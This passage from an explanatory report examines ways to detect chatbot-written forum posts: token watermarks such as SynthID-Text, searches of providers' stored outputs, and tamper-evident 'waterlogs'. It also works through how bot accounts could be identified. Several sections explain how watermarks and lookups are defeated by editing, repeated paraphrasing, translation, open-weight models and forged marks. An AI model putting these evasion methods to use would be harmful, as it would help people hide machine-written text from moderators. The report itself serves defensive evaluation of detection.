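A forum that wanted to catch a typical marked post of 25 tokens would therefore have to accept about 10,000 wrong flags per million human posts of that length. At 100 tokens, it would have to accept only about 11 by an exact calculation. The normal approximation gives about 2, which is slightly too optimistic. A threshold of $z = 4$, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues use as an example, corresponds to about 30 wrong flags per million, but most marked posts of 25 tokens would score below it.

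These error rates don't depend on how a person writes, because the key assigns the colours without regard to style. A non-native speaker with a small vocabulary and a novelist both use green tokens at the chance rate. This is an advantage over detectors that look for predictable wording. However, someone who quotes a chatbot's answer at length to disagree with it can still be flagged, since the quoted words carry the mark.

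Stronger watermarks can be detected in shorter texts. If half the vocabulary were green and the software never chose a red token, 16 tokens would be enough to reach $z = 4$. But the software would then have to avoid half the vocabulary at every step, even when the only correct word was red.

### How SynthID-Text works

Google's scheme, SynthID-Text, holds a tournament for each token. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, gives the procedure, which for a tournament of two rounds would be:

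1. The software draws four candidates according to the LLM's probabilities. The same word can come up more than once, so the draw might be "rest", "rise", "rest" and "sit".
2. For each round, a function of a secret key, the preceding tokens and the candidate assigns each word a 0 or a 1.
3. The candidates meet in pairs. A word with a 1 beats a word with a 0, and the software settles ties at random. If "rise" and "sit" have a 1 in the first round and "rest" has a 0, then "rise" and "sit" go through.
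4. The winners meet in the second round, with new values. If "rise" now has a 1 and "sit" a 0, the LLM's next word is "rise".

Real tournaments have more rounds, and each extra round doubles the number of candidates. The checker recomputes the zeros and ones for every token in a text and averages them. The average is about 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text. Because the key favours no word in advance, each of the four draws has the same chance of winning, averaged over all possible keys, so a word with a probability of 50% still wins half the time. This is true of the version that Nemecek and colleagues call non-distortionary, but SynthID-Text also has a stronger version that shifts the probabilities.

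Google tested the watermark on nearly 20 million live Gemini responses. It served marked text to some users and found no statistically significant difference in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). Google ran this test itself and published only overall results. The results fit the theory, but the test measured whether users liked the answers, not how many marked answers a checker would catch.

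The best independent figures on detecting SynthID-Text come from Nemecek and colleagues, who ran its public code on two open-weight models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model answered 500 open-ended questions with the watermark and without it. At a false positive rate of 1%, the checker detected 39% of marked passages at 200 tokens and between 56% and 59% at 400. This is far below the 99% in the green-token calculation, partly because the non-distortionary version preserves the model's own probabilities. The researchers also used a simple average as the score, and a trained checker might do better.

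If 5% of a forum's posts were marked and all of them were 200 tokens long, a checker with these rates would flag 195 of the 500 marked posts in every 10,000. It would also flag 95 human posts, so about a third of its flags would be wrong.

Anyone can download the SynthID-Text code and use it with their own key, but checking Gemini's text requires Google's key. According to Google, the public code can classify text as "watermarked", "not watermarked" or "uncertain", and the user sets the two thresholds that separate these results. Without the provider's key, a moderator could use the code to check text from their own LLM but not a suspicious post from someone else's.

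SynthID marks text today, but members of the public can't use it to check text. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* describes how people can check an image, video or audio clip by uploading it to Gemini, Search or Chrome, but offers no equivalent for a pasted post. Google also built a separate portal, SynthID Detector, which it first tested with journalists and media professionals, according to Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*.

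### Predictable wording, edits and translation

These watermarks all work only on tokens for which the LLM has a real choice. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence that names Isaac Newton's most famous work, "Principia", where the only right continuation is "Mathematica", so the watermark cannot influence that word. A forum answer that consists of a recipe's quantities, a part number or a line from a manual leaves little room for a watermark, however long the answer is.

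The effect is clearest in code. Nemecek and colleagues had their two models solve 364 programming problems, and between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark. The checker's AUROC was only 0.55 and 0.57, little better than guessing. On a programming forum, checking the code in a post would be nearly useless, though the explanation around it might still be long enough for the watermark to be detected.

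Editing a text removes the signal from more tokens than were changed, because the test for each token also uses the tokens before it. In the reference version of SynthID-Text that Desyatirikov used, the test uses the previous four. If someone replaces a quarter of a text's tokens at random, the chance that a token and the four before it all survive is $0.75^5$, or 24%, so the other 76% of tokens no longer carry any signal. If the test in the green-token example used four previous tokens instead of one, such an edit would cut the typical $z$ of a 200-token post from 6.5 to about 1.5.

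OpenAI found a similar drop when it tested its own watermark, textGrain. At a target false positive rate of 1%, the test detected about 80% of 200-token passages, but only 17% after a quarter of the words had changed, according to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026). The 80% is only loosely comparable with the 39% for SynthID-Text, because the two tests used different LLMs and different texts. Changes concentrated in one paragraph would reduce detection less than the same number scattered through the post, because they would leave long stretches intact.

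A member who doesn't want to edit by hand can ask a second LLM to reword the post. This replaces the first provider's word choices, and Aaronson already conceded that it would defeat the scheme. Nemecek and colleagues, reviewing later research, conclude that paraphrasing greatly weakens the signal and that translation destroys it. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, go further and argue that no strong watermark can survive someone who keeps adapting the text to remove it. The theoretical result behind such claims assumes that this person can produce rewrites and judge their quality, which anyone with access to another chatbot can generally do.

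Rewording can also put a mark on text that had none. If the member in Lisbon has Claude translate her own Portuguese reply, the English version carries Claude's watermark, because Claude chose every English word. If she writes in English and Claude corrects only her grammar, it adds too few words to hold a clear signal. Anthropic says that a detected mark doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. A watermark check could therefore flag her own reply as chatbot-written, much as a detector could, though it is less likely to flag light polishing.

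### Forged marks and models without marks

A forged mark makes a checker attribute text to an LLM that didn't write it. The easiest way to forge one doesn't require knowing the key. Someone could have a chatbot write a long, harmless post about food safety, then change "never" to "always" in one sentence. Nearly all of the mark would survive, so the provider's check would still show that its LLM was involved, even though a person made the sentence dangerous. A forum member caught posting abuse could use the same trick to blame a chatbot.

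A more ambitious forger tries to learn the pattern itself by sending a watermarked LLM thousands of prompts and seeing which words come up unusually often after particular other words. The forger can then favour those words in text from another source. This is easiest if the provider uses the same green list at every position. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) explains that in this simplified version of the scheme, the green list is itself the secret key. A forger who has worked out the list can therefore mark text just as the provider does. Lists that change with the preceding tokens are harder to learn, but they make the watermark easier to damage by editing the text.

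Giving everyone the secret key would let any forum run the check, but it would also let anyone forge the mark. Publicly detectable watermarks avoid this because the provider marks text with a private key, and others check it with a public key that can't create marks. Fairoze, Garg and Jha designed a scheme of this kind. A person could still check one draft after another until the mark disappeared, which is also a weakness of the EA Forum's instant labels. A provider that runs the checker itself can at least limit the number of queries.

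Open-weight models are a larger gap. The watermark is normally added by the software that picks tokens, outside the neural network, and whoever runs the model controls that software. Nemecek and colleagues could produce marked and unmarked versions of every answer because they had downloaded their models. The owner of the sourdough script could also download a model and leave the watermark off. Developers can instead train a model so that its own probabilities contain the pattern, but whoever has the model's files can retrain it to remove the pattern.

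### Which providers mark text now

The large providers began marking text more widely in the second half of 2026, when new EU rules took effect.

| Provider | Text that carries a watermark | Who can check text |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Output from 19 Claude models, worldwide, in its apps and through its API | Approved organisations such as regulators, media, researchers and schools |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex text for eligible users in the EU, and API text if the customer opts in | Researchers first |
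| Google | Replies in the Gemini app and on its website | No public check for text |

*API stands for application programming interface, which lets a customer's software send requests to an LLM directly.*

Anthropic's mark is a version of SynthID-Text, and the company applies it worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the mark to one region. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the mark also covers Claude when customers reach it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Six older models may not carry the mark reliably if the customer changes settings such as temperature, which controls how strongly the software favours likely tokens. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely token, leaving no random choice for a watermark to replace. Someone who writes a script to use Claude can change these settings, unlike people who use the Claude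 app.

OpenAI announced its text watermark, textGrain, on October 5, 2026. *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that API customers anywhere can also turn it on. An honest business may want to, but someone running a bot account has no reason to. A forum member who pastes ChatGPT's answer from a browser in Lisbon is therefore more likely to post watermarked text than a member who does the same in Chicago, or a script that requests thousands of answers through the API. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations, and the company is giving researchers access to its detector first.

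Google DeepMind (2024) announced text marking for the Gemini app and website, but it is unclear whether the text that developers get through the Gemini API is also marked.

Outsiders cannot verify most of this. Desyatirikov tried to determine whether Claude's answers were watermarked by examining the answers alone. The audit involved repeatedly asking Claude to write a long number and then choose one of four fruits, changing only the number's last digit. If a watermark uses the preceding tokens, the fruit chosen most often should depend on that digit. A published test of this kind found no sign of a watermark in ten attempts on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is marked.

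A redesigned version did find a difference between models. The share of answers naming the model's favourite fruit varied by 57 percentage points between digits on Fable, compared with 7 and 12 points on Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5, two Claude models that had no mark at the time. Anthropic then added marks to both. In November, Sonnet 5's figure was 47 points, up from 12, and its pattern across digits was nearly the same as Fable's. Haiku 4.5's share still varied very little.

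Sonnet 5's change is good evidence that the test was detecting a watermark, but it isn't conclusive. An unmarked open-weight model produced a variation of 59 points in the same test, presumably because it was more likely to choose certain fruits after certain digits. Only Anthropic's own checker could settle whether a given answer carries the mark.

### A lookup without names or dates

A keyed check is already a simple way to look up where a text came from. Unlike a search of stored outputs, it doesn't require the provider to keep copies of what it generated, because the test needs only the key and the submitted text.

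Each check covers only one provider. Claude's key can't detect ChatGPT's mark, and Nemecek and colleagues found no shared interface for checking several providers at once, so a forum would have to submit the same post to each of them. A negative result is also less informative than a positive one, because even if every provider reported no mark, the post could still have come from an open-weight model, an unmarked API or a chatbot whose answer someone had reworded.

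Detecting a watermark normally doesn't identify the customer or the date. If Anthropic uses the same key for every Claude customer, text from one person and text from a script running 500 accounts carry the same mark. Anthropic says that nothing in its watermark or key can reveal the user, the organisation or the conversation. A provider that changed its key every month could tell roughly when its LLM wrote a text from which key matched, but not which customer it wrote the text for.

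A provider could also make the mark identify the customer, either by giving each customer a separate key or by using the pattern to encode a short message such as an account number. Nemecek and colleagues point out that no outside test can tell whether a provider is doing this, so Anthropic's assurance that its mark leaves out the customer can't be verified until an independent auditor can inspect how the company manages its keys.

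Using a separate key for each customer would also require longer posts. With one key and 45% green tokens, a post needs about 106 tokens for its typical $z$ to correspond to a false positive rate of one in a million. If the provider has a million customers and tries every key, each human-written post has a million chances to match by accident. Keeping the overall rate at one in a million then requires a rate of one in a trillion per key, which corresponds to a $z$ of about 7 and a post of about 230 tokens. A three-line reply would be too short to trace to a customer, even if the provider had designed its watermark for that purpose.

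## How would a lookup in a provider's records work?

A provider that stores everything its LLM writes can search those records for a suspicious post, whether or not the text carries a watermark. Aaronson raised this idea in 2022, in the same lecture that described OpenAI's watermark. The company already runs the server, so it could save every output. Aaronson thought this was feasible, and perhaps necessary in serious police cases, but saw two problems. Telling one person whether the model wrote a certain text might reveal how somebody else had used it. The database would also contain text that anyone could have produced, such as a list of the first hundred prime numbers, so a match would not be evidence of where a particular copy of that text came from.

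Tian, Curl and Huang (2023) also listed "output logs" as a type of detection in *Invitation for Public Input on Generative AI*, a comment sent to the US president's science advisers. They expected logs to identify AI text with high certainty, but also to be costly, intrusive and hard to impose on every provider. They suggested combining logs with detectors like GPTZero, which Tian had developed.

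Another group of researchers proposed that year requiring developers to demonstrate a reliable detection tool before releasing a generative model to the public. Anyone could then submit a text to the tool for free and learn whether the model had written all or part of it. The rule would allow any method that worked well enough, which could include watermarking, but the group thought private logs deserved more attention. Searching a log is much like checking for plagiarism, and several companies that build LLMs are also experts in search.

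The tool would give a probability for a short text, or no answer if the text was too short to judge. In a longer text, it could mark the suspicious passages. A company that built its product on another developer's model would not need its own tool, because that developer's tool would also cover the product's output.

### Finding the nearest stored output

Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, worked out such a lookup and tested it. It has four steps:

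1. The provider saves every output of its LLM.
2. A program called an encoder turns each saved output into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Similar texts get similar vectors.
3. When someone submits a post, the encoder turns it into a vector too, and the software compares this with every saved one.
4. If the closest saved output is similar enough, the provider reports a match.

With $\mathbf{y}'$ for the post's vector and $\mathbf{y}_i$ for the vector of the $i$-th saved output, the score is

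$$\text{score} = \max_i \frac{\mathbf{y}' \cdot \mathbf{y}_i}{|\mathbf{y}'|\,|\mathbf{y}_i|}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, as they do for identical texts. The provider chooses a threshold $T$ and reports a match if the score is above it. A lower threshold catches more reworded text, but it also flags more people who happened to write something similar.

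Krishna and colleagues tried two ways of comparing texts. One uses P-SP, an encoder trained to recognise paraphrases, and therefore compares meanings. The other uses BM25, a standard formula in search engines, which looks for shared words and gives more weight to rare ones. BM25 picks the most promising saved output, and a second formula then measures how many words it shares with the post:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{2s}{n+m}$$

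Here $s$ is the number of words the two texts have in common, and $n$ and $m$ are their lengths in words. BM25 did better in most of the tests, even though it doesn't account for synonyms.

The provider can answer yes or no without showing the saved text. Even that answer reveals something about other people's conversations, so Krishna and colleagues would restrict lookups to trusted users such as teachers.

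### One answer, matched in three ways

Suppose a chatbot has told someone: "Your loaf collapses because the dough has proofed too long. Shorten the final rise and bake it cold from the fridge." The provider saves these 21 words. Four replies then appear on the baking forum:

- **Copied:** the same 21 words.
- **Lightly edited:** the same text, with "Reduce" instead of "Shorten" and "straight" instead of "cold".
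- **Reworded:** "Overproofing makes bread sink. Give it less time after shaping, then put it in the oven while still chilled."
- **The baker's own:** "My loaf collapses too when the dough has proofed too long. I now bake it from the fridge."

| Reply | Whole text identical? | Word overlap | Similar meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | Yes | 1.00 | Yes |
| Lightly edited | No | 0.90 | Yes |
| Reworded | No | 0.10 | Yes |
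| The baker's own | No | 0.67 | Yes |

*An invented example. The overlap follows the formula above.*

Exact matching finds only the copy, although a search for the first sentence alone would also find the edited version. Fuzzy matching, which tolerates small differences, finds both at a threshold of 0.8. It misses the reworded reply, and any threshold low enough to catch that reply would also flag the baker. Semantic matching, which compares meanings, easily finds the reworded reply, but it may also flag the baker, who gives nearly the same advice.

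Semantic matching is risky here because the advice is common. It would be much safer if the chatbot had told a long story about a particular loaf, because a person would be very unlikely to come up with the same story independently. Paraphrasing software tends to keep more of the original words than the reworded reply does here, which helps explain why a method based on shared words did so well in the tests.

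Word overlap also gives low scores to partial copies, which matters on forums because people often paste only part of a chatbot's answer. If a member posts one paragraph of a five-paragraph answer unchanged, the overlap is only about 0.33, even though every word of the post is in the saved text. Krishna and colleagues identified 86% of texts that consisted of half an output and all of the complete outputs. A provider could avoid most of these misses by saving each paragraph as a separate entry or by searching for identical passages.

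### Rewording the text

Saving outputs was meant to catch paraphrased text, which evaded the other detection methods of the time. To show this, Krishna and colleagues trained a paraphrasing model, DIPPER, on different English translations of the same foreign novels. DIPPER can reword several sentences at once and change their order. Three teachers and editors compared 60 of its paraphrases with the originals and rated the meaning as nearly or approximately the same about 81% of the time.

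Paraphrasing cut *DetectGPT*'s detection rate from 70.3% to 4.6% on text that GPT-2 XL, an LLM from 2019, had written to continue Wikipedia passages. A second test was closer to forum use because the LLMs answered questions from r/explainlikeimfive, a subreddit where people ask for simple explanations, and the human texts were Reddit users' answers to the same questions.

| Method | GPT-2 XL, original | GPT-2 XL, reworded | GPT-3.5, original | GPT-3.5, reworded |
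|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 100% | 56% | not tested | not tested |
| *DetectGPT* | 75% | 8% | 1% | 0% |
| OpenAI's classifier | 59% | 33% | 41% | 38% |
| Saved outputs (BM25) | 100% | 98% | 100% | 96% |

*Share of machine-written answers detected at a false positive rate of 1%, with DIPPER's strongest settings. From Krishna and colleagues.*

The watermark here was the green-token scheme. The detectors are all obsolete, so their poor results don't carry over to Pangram or today's GPTZero. The result for saved outputs is less dated, because a search doesn't depend on how human the text sounds. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) derives a limit on what any detector can infer from the text itself. That limit doesn't apply to a lookup, because a provider also has a record of what its LLM wrote.

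These results come from a collection of only 3,000 outputs, and some were worse. When GPT-3.5 had continued Wikipedia passages, the BM25 search found only 37% of the heavily reworded versions. One possible explanation is that GPT-3.5 had learned the articles in training, so its continuations resembled the real ones and the threshold had to be high to avoid flagging the real ones. A similar problem could arise on a forum when a question has a standard answer that both people and chatbots would give.

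Paraphrasing a text several times makes it harder to detect than paraphrasing it once. Sadasivan and colleagues used DIPPER or Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open-weight model, to reword news-style passages of about 300 tokens up to five times in a row. This lowered the accuracy of Krishna and colleagues' lookup from 100% to below 60%, and the detection rate of the green-token watermark from 99.3% to 9.7%.

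Paraphrasing lost some of the text's meaning. Raters gave 70% of DIPPER's paraphrases and 83% of Llama's high marks for preserving the content. The loss might worry someone trying to pass an exam, but it probably wouldn't matter to a spammer with hundreds of accounts.

If a member uses another company's chatbot to reword a post, a search of that company's records would still find an exact match for the reworded version. To leave no record anywhere, the member has to use an open-weight model, as Sadasivan and colleagues did. This takes more effort than pasting text into a second website, but not much more for someone who already runs a script.

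### From 15 million outputs to billions

A real provider would have far more than 3,000 outputs to search, and the more it saves, the more likely one of them is to resemble a human post by chance. Krishna and colleagues tested how much this matters using two collections of text by a fine-tuned T5-XXL, an older LLM from Google. One collection imitated books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and the other imitated Wikipedia articles. They searched each collection for matches to paraphrased versions of 2,000 of its texts, keeping the false positive rate at 1%.

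| Collection | Paraphrases found among 1 million outputs | Among 15 million outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Project Gutenberg | 98.3% | 97.3% |
| Wikipedia | 90.0% | 80.4% |

Unaltered texts always matched, whatever the size of the collection. The Wikipedia result is probably the better guide to an advice forum, because factual texts on the same subject share names and technical terms, while passages from stories have less in common.

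Fifteen million outputs is still a small number compared with ChatGPT's traffic, which Krishna and colleagues put at about 2 billion visits a month in 2023. If the detection rate for Wikipedia paraphrases kept falling by 9.6 points with every fifteenfold increase, it would be about 63% for one month of ChatGPT's outputs. This is a rough extrapolation, and the rate might fall less with a better search method. Krishna and colleagues are optimistic because BM25 is a basic method that nobody had adapted to this task.

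A provider could easily store the text its chatbot generates. At an average of 500 tokens per visit, 2 billion monthly visits produce a trillion tokens, or about 5 terabytes of text, which fits on one portable hard drive. Chatbots now have more users and often write longer answers, but even a provider that produced 100 times as much text would need only 500 terabytes a month. Krishna and colleagues compare their estimate with Google's search index, which takes up more than 100,000 terabytes.

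Searching the outputs takes more resources than storing them. A computer comparable to a good laptop took one second to search 15 million outputs, so it would need roughly 130 seconds to search 2 billion. At that speed, checking 10,000 posts a day for a forum would keep 15 such computers running around the clock. Search engines search far larger collections in under a second by using an index, which lets them skip nearly all the entries, and a provider could do the same.

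A provider could also search a shorter period. Krishna and colleagues suggest this for teachers, who know when they set an assignment and when students handed it in. Forums have better information, because every question and reply is timestamped. If someone asks about sourdough at noon and a chatbot writes a reply that appears at 5 p.m., it most likely wrote the reply during those five hours. At 2023 traffic levels, ChatGPT would have produced about 14 million outputs in that time, close to the size of the larger test collections. Searching them would take about a second and produce fewer accidental matches than searching the whole month. The search would miss a spammer who posts the same prepared text under every question, but a forum can spot repeated posts without a provider's help.

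### Putting the records in a search engine

A memo from the Federation of American Scientists, *Strengthening Information Integrity with Provenance for AI-Generated Text Using 'Fuzzy Provenance' Solutions*, proposes a simpler kind of lookup that anyone could use. Companies would let search engines index what their free chatbots had written. A reader could highlight a suspicious claim and click "learn more about this text". The search engine would then show web pages containing exactly the same words. Chatbot records would come first, with a label such as "ChatGPT Record".

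Each conversation would get its own web address and a date. The record would contain only the chatbot's side, after the company had removed personal details. The memo, written for the US government that took office in 2025, treats indexing these records as optional because they might reveal information about users. The rest of the proposal would show readers any watermark information and any matching web pages, and it would work without the records.

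"Fuzzy provenance" uses exact matching. The word "fuzzy" refers to what a reader can conclude from a match, since the same sentence can appear in several places for different reasons. A reader who found that a miracle cure appeared only in a chatbot's records and on unreliable websites would have reason to doubt it, but would have to make that judgement alone.

Exact matching needs no special software, because search engines already offer it, and a moderator would not have to ask each company separately. It also produces few accidental matches when the passage is long. But a member who changed a word in every sentence would leave only short fragments to search for. The index would also exclude paid models and the API, which the sourdough script uses. Of the four replies to the sourdough question, the index could at best find the pasted one and the translated one, if both members had used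 a free chatbot.

If users had to opt in, most conversations would probably be missing. The memo acknowledges that giving users this choice could make the records much less reliable as evidence.

### Checking the provider's answer

A forum that asks a provider whether its model wrote a post has to trust the reply. The provider might falsely deny that its model wrote something harmful, or claim a text that a person wrote. In *A Waterlog for Detecting and Tracing Synthetic Text from Large Language Models*, Brimhall, Weller and colleagues propose a way to make such lies detectable. The provider would keep a "waterlog", a searchable list of its model's outputs that it can add to but can't secretly change.

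To make the list searchable without publishing the text, Brimhall and colleagues use a similarity-preserving hash. An ordinary cryptographic hash turns a text into a short string of bits that changes completely if a single letter does, so it can only find exact copies. With a similarity-preserving hash, similar texts get similar strings. An encoder first turns the text into a vector. The software then compares the vector with 1,024 random directions and writes a 1 if the vector points towards a direction and a 0 if it points away. If the angle between two texts' vectors is $\theta$, the chance that they have the same bit in a given position is

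$$p = 1 - \frac{\theta}{\pi}$$

Two texts whose vectors are 18° apart share about 922 of their 1,024 bits. At 90°, they would share about half, as two random strings do.

The system combines the list's entries in a Merkle tree so that tampering can be detected. It computes an ordinary hash of every entry, then a hash of each pair of hashes, and so on until only one is left, called the root. The root is public, and changing any entry would change it. To prove that an entry is in the list, the operator supplies the other hashes needed to compute the root from that entry. For a list of 2 billion entries, this takes only about 31 hashes. Browser makers and others already use public logs of this kind to catch fraudulent security certificates for websites.

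A waterlog would work as follows:

1. The LLM writes an answer. The provider computes its similarity hash and seals the user's identity and the prompt in a "commitment", a coded value that the provider can open later but can't alter.
2. The operator of the log adds the hash and the commitment, and returns a proof that it has done so. The user receives this proof with the answer and can complain if it is missing or wrong.
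3. A moderator later finds a suspicious post and computes its similarity hash. The log returns all entries with similar hashes, along with proofs.
4. If there is a match, the moderator can ask the provider to open the commitment.

The hardest part is proving that there was no match, because a dishonest operator could leave a match out. The log therefore has an index. The software takes 478 different samples of 31 bits from every hash, and each sample determines one slot in the index. An error-correcting code first rounds each sample, so two samples that differ in a single bit still lead to the same slot about one time in 16. In the tests, an entry counted as a match if it shared at least 304 of the 478 slots with the post. The index has its own tree of hashes, so the operator can prove that it has shown everything in the slots the moderator asked about.

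Some entries will land in the same slot as the post by chance. For a provider that produces 8 million outputs a day, Brimhall and colleagues expect each search to turn up about 60 such entries per day of records, or 21,900 for a full year. Most would share only one slot with the post and fall well short of 304. But this estimate assumes that hashes are spread evenly, and thousands of answers to the same popular question would have similar hashes.

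Brimhall and colleagues built a waterlog called DREDGE and compared it with the green-token watermark on text by two older LLMs, GPT-2 and OPT-13B.

| Change to the text | Watermark | Waterlog |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9–100% | 100% |
| Synonyms for up to half the words | 61–96% | 79–96% |
| Spelling mistakes in half the words | 55–90% | 82–99% |
| Paraphrase by DIPPER | 64–71% | 88–97% |

*Share of machine-written texts detected at a false positive rate of 1%. Ranges cover two LLMs and two kinds of text.*

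Both methods worked well on texts with the beginning cut off, until more than half was missing. After that, the waterlog did much worse, because the remaining text no longer had the same overall meaning. A waterlog might therefore miss a post that contains only the last paragraph of a long answer, even if the member copied it word for word.

The test version was slow. Adding an entry to the index took about 6 to 18 seconds with the log software that produced the proofs, compared with less than a tenth of a second when the index was held in a computer's memory without the proofs. ChatGPT averaged roughly 770 visits per second in 2023, so a provider would need to run thousands of these operations at once. Brimhall and colleagues blame the software they used and point to faster systems that messaging services have built for a similar purpose. The index would also take up more space than the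 text it covers. If each of the 478 pointers took up 8 bytes, the index would need 3.8 kilobytes per output, while an average answer contains 2.5 kilobytes of text.

The proofs cover only what entered the log. If a provider agreed to leave one customer's outputs out, a search would find none of them, and every proof would still be valid. Brimhall and colleagues rule this out by assuming that providers and users don't conspire when the LLM writes the text. An operator could also show different people different versions of the log, which they could detect only by comparing the roots they had received. The provider could refuse to open a commitment, although the moderator would already know by then that the post was probably machine-written.

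### Posts that a lookup would misjudge

Short replies are hard to match reliably. Krishna and colleagues cut their paraphrased texts to different lengths and searched 2 million outputs for matches. At 20 tokens, the search found matches for fewer than 25% of the texts. The rate then rose quickly with length and began to level off at about 50 tokens, or some 38 words. A watermark or a free detector may need a few hundred tokens, so a lookup could check many posts that are too short for those methods, though it would not help with one-line replies.

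An unaltered short reply from a chatbot would match the records, but so would many short replies written by people. Suppose one in a million chatbot answers contains the sentence "Feed your starter twice a day." Among 2 billion outputs a month, it would appear 2,000 times, and a post by someone who wrote it unaided would also match. Aaronson's prime number example illustrates the same problem. A provider could reduce the problem by reporting how many separate conversations contained the text, because a match with 2,000 conversations is hardly evidence that a chatbot wrote the post.

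A lookup could also wrongly flag people who quote well-known texts. LLMs can reproduce the Gettysburg Address word for word, for example, and the provider saves those outputs like any others, so a member who quotes the speech in a history thread would match the records. Krishna and colleagues suggest searching the LLM's training data as well. If a passage is in both places, the LLM has probably memorised something a person wrote. This wouldn't help with human writing pasted into a chatbot if the text is too new to be in the training data.

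That gap would allow someone to frame another member. A troll could copy the baker's reply into a chatbot, ask it to repeat the text, and then report the baker for using AI. The provider would find a perfect match, but the chatbot's version would be newer than the baker's post, which would expose the trick. Brimhall and colleagues rely on the same reasoning, and they think it would be difficult to guess in advance exactly what somebody was going to write. A lookup that answered only yes or no would omit the date needed to clear the baker.

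Dates don't help the member in Lisbon. If she writes a reply in English and asks a chatbot to correct the commas, the chatbot returns the whole reply and the provider saves it. Her post then matches the records exactly, although nearly every word is hers. A watermark would be barely detectable in her text, and a good detector would probably label it human, so a lookup is more likely than either to misidentify her as a bot. To avoid this, the provider would have to keep the prompt too, compare it with the output, and report how much of the text the user had supplied.

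Setting the threshold for a match is another difficulty. With a watermark, a provider can calculate the false positive rate in advance. Krishna and colleagues have no such formula for saved outputs, so a provider would have to measure the rate on real human posts. It would also have to repeat the measurement as the records grew, because a human post that matched nothing at first could match an output saved later. They used a rate of 1% in their tests but consider even that too high for practical use. A provider that reported only nearly identical passages of some length could achieve a much lower rate but would miss most reworded posts.

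As with watermarks, a forum has to ask every provider separately, and the false matches add up. If ten providers each wrongly match 1% of human posts, up to 10% of human posts will match somewhere. To keep the total at 1%, each provider's rate would have to be about 0.1%. The researchers who wanted to make detection a condition of release foresaw the need for a single tool that would send a text to every major provider and combine the answers. They thought a company, a non-profit, a regulator or the providers themselves could run it, and that it would only need to cover the most popular models.

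Such a tool would still miss text from open-weight models and anything a provider had already deleted.

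## Could a lookup identify bot accounts?

Looking up a single post can't identify a bot account, because a chatbot's answer matches the provider's records whether a member pasted it in or a script posted it. A forum could learn more by submitting all of an account's posts, or the posts of many accounts together, though how much more depends on what the provider sends back.

### Three possible answers

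At a minimum, the provider would answer yes or no for each text. It could also return a code for the customer who received the text, without naming them. Two posts written for the same customer would have the same code. The most revealing answer would be the customer's identity, such as the name and payment details on the account.

| Who is posting | Yes or no | Customer code | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|
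| The member in Lisbon, who has every reply translated | Every post matches | One code, one forum account | Her name |
| A member who pastes in every reply | Every post matches | One code, one forum account | The member's name |
| A script with one account | Every post matches | One code, one forum account | Its owner's name |
| An operator with 50 accounts | Every post matches | One code, 50 forum accounts | The operator's name |

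*An invented example. It assumes that each person uses one customer account with one provider, and that the lookup finds every post.*

If the lookup answers only yes or no, all four look the same. A customer code distinguishes the operator with 50 accounts. No text detector can do this directly, since two accounts that use the same chatbot have similar wording whether or not one person runs both. The provider could calculate a different code for each forum that asks, so that forums couldn't combine their results to track a customer across sites.

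OpenAI has manually linked ChatGPT output to social media accounts. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user connected to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, who generated seven tweets with one prompt. Investigators found six of them on six different X accounts, and someone who saw only those tweets would have had little reason to suspect a common source. The investigators also found exact copies of many of the user's other comments on X and Telegram accounts that declared no connection to Rybar.

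However, a common source doesn't prove that one person controls the accounts. OpenAI couldn't establish how the text had reached the accounts, some of which also seem to have posted material that its models hadn't written. One operator may run them all, or a supplier may send text to several independent owners. For example, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that agencies in Kenya commonly pay local influencers to push a message. If an agency wrote the posts with Claude, real people's accounts would share a customer code.

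Fake accounts aren't necessarily automated. Another operation in OpenAI's report defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina. Its instructions required each fake account to post 20 times a day, which a person can do by hand. A customer code could have exposed much of that network without showing whether a script ran any of it. A code could also have linked the 34 accounts in the r/changemyview experiment if the team had used one customer account, even though a person reviewed every comment.

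The customer's identity would be more useful to the police than to a moderator, because it shows who opened the AI account but not whether a script posted the text. It may also be false. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so Iranian propagandists registered with foreign phone numbers and hid their location. Investigators identified them partly because they kept mentioning their employers and job titles to Claude. In a hacking case, attackers used a stolen API key for about three weeks. An identity lookup on anything they generated with it would have identified the key's owner instead of the attackers.

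### Forty posts from one account

Checking many posts from one account makes accidental matches less of a problem. As an illustration, take a member who has written all 40 of her posts herself. Suppose each has a 1% chance of matching a stored output by accident, which is the false positive rate that Krishna and colleagues used in their tests. If the forum flagged every account with at least one match, she would have a 33% chance of being flagged. If it required five matches, and the errors were independent, the chance would be

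$$\sum_{k=5}^{40}\binom{40}{k}\,0.01^k\,0.99^{40-k} \approx 0.00005$$

or about 5 in 100,000. Across a million accounts like hers, the forum would wrongly flag about 50 instead of about 331,000.

The five-match rule would catch most accounts that post only machine-written text, even if the lookup missed most of their posts. If the lookup found only 20% of those posts, an account with 40 of them would have a 92% chance of reaching five matches.

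In practice, errors aren't independent, because people repeat themselves. A member who answers the same beginner's question every week will use much the same words each time, and a member of a history forum may keep quoting the same speeches. Suppose 1% of the million members have a 20% chance of an accidental match on each post, and the others have about a 0.8% chance. The average is still 1%, but the forum would now wrongly flag about 9,300 accounts, nearly all of them from that small group.

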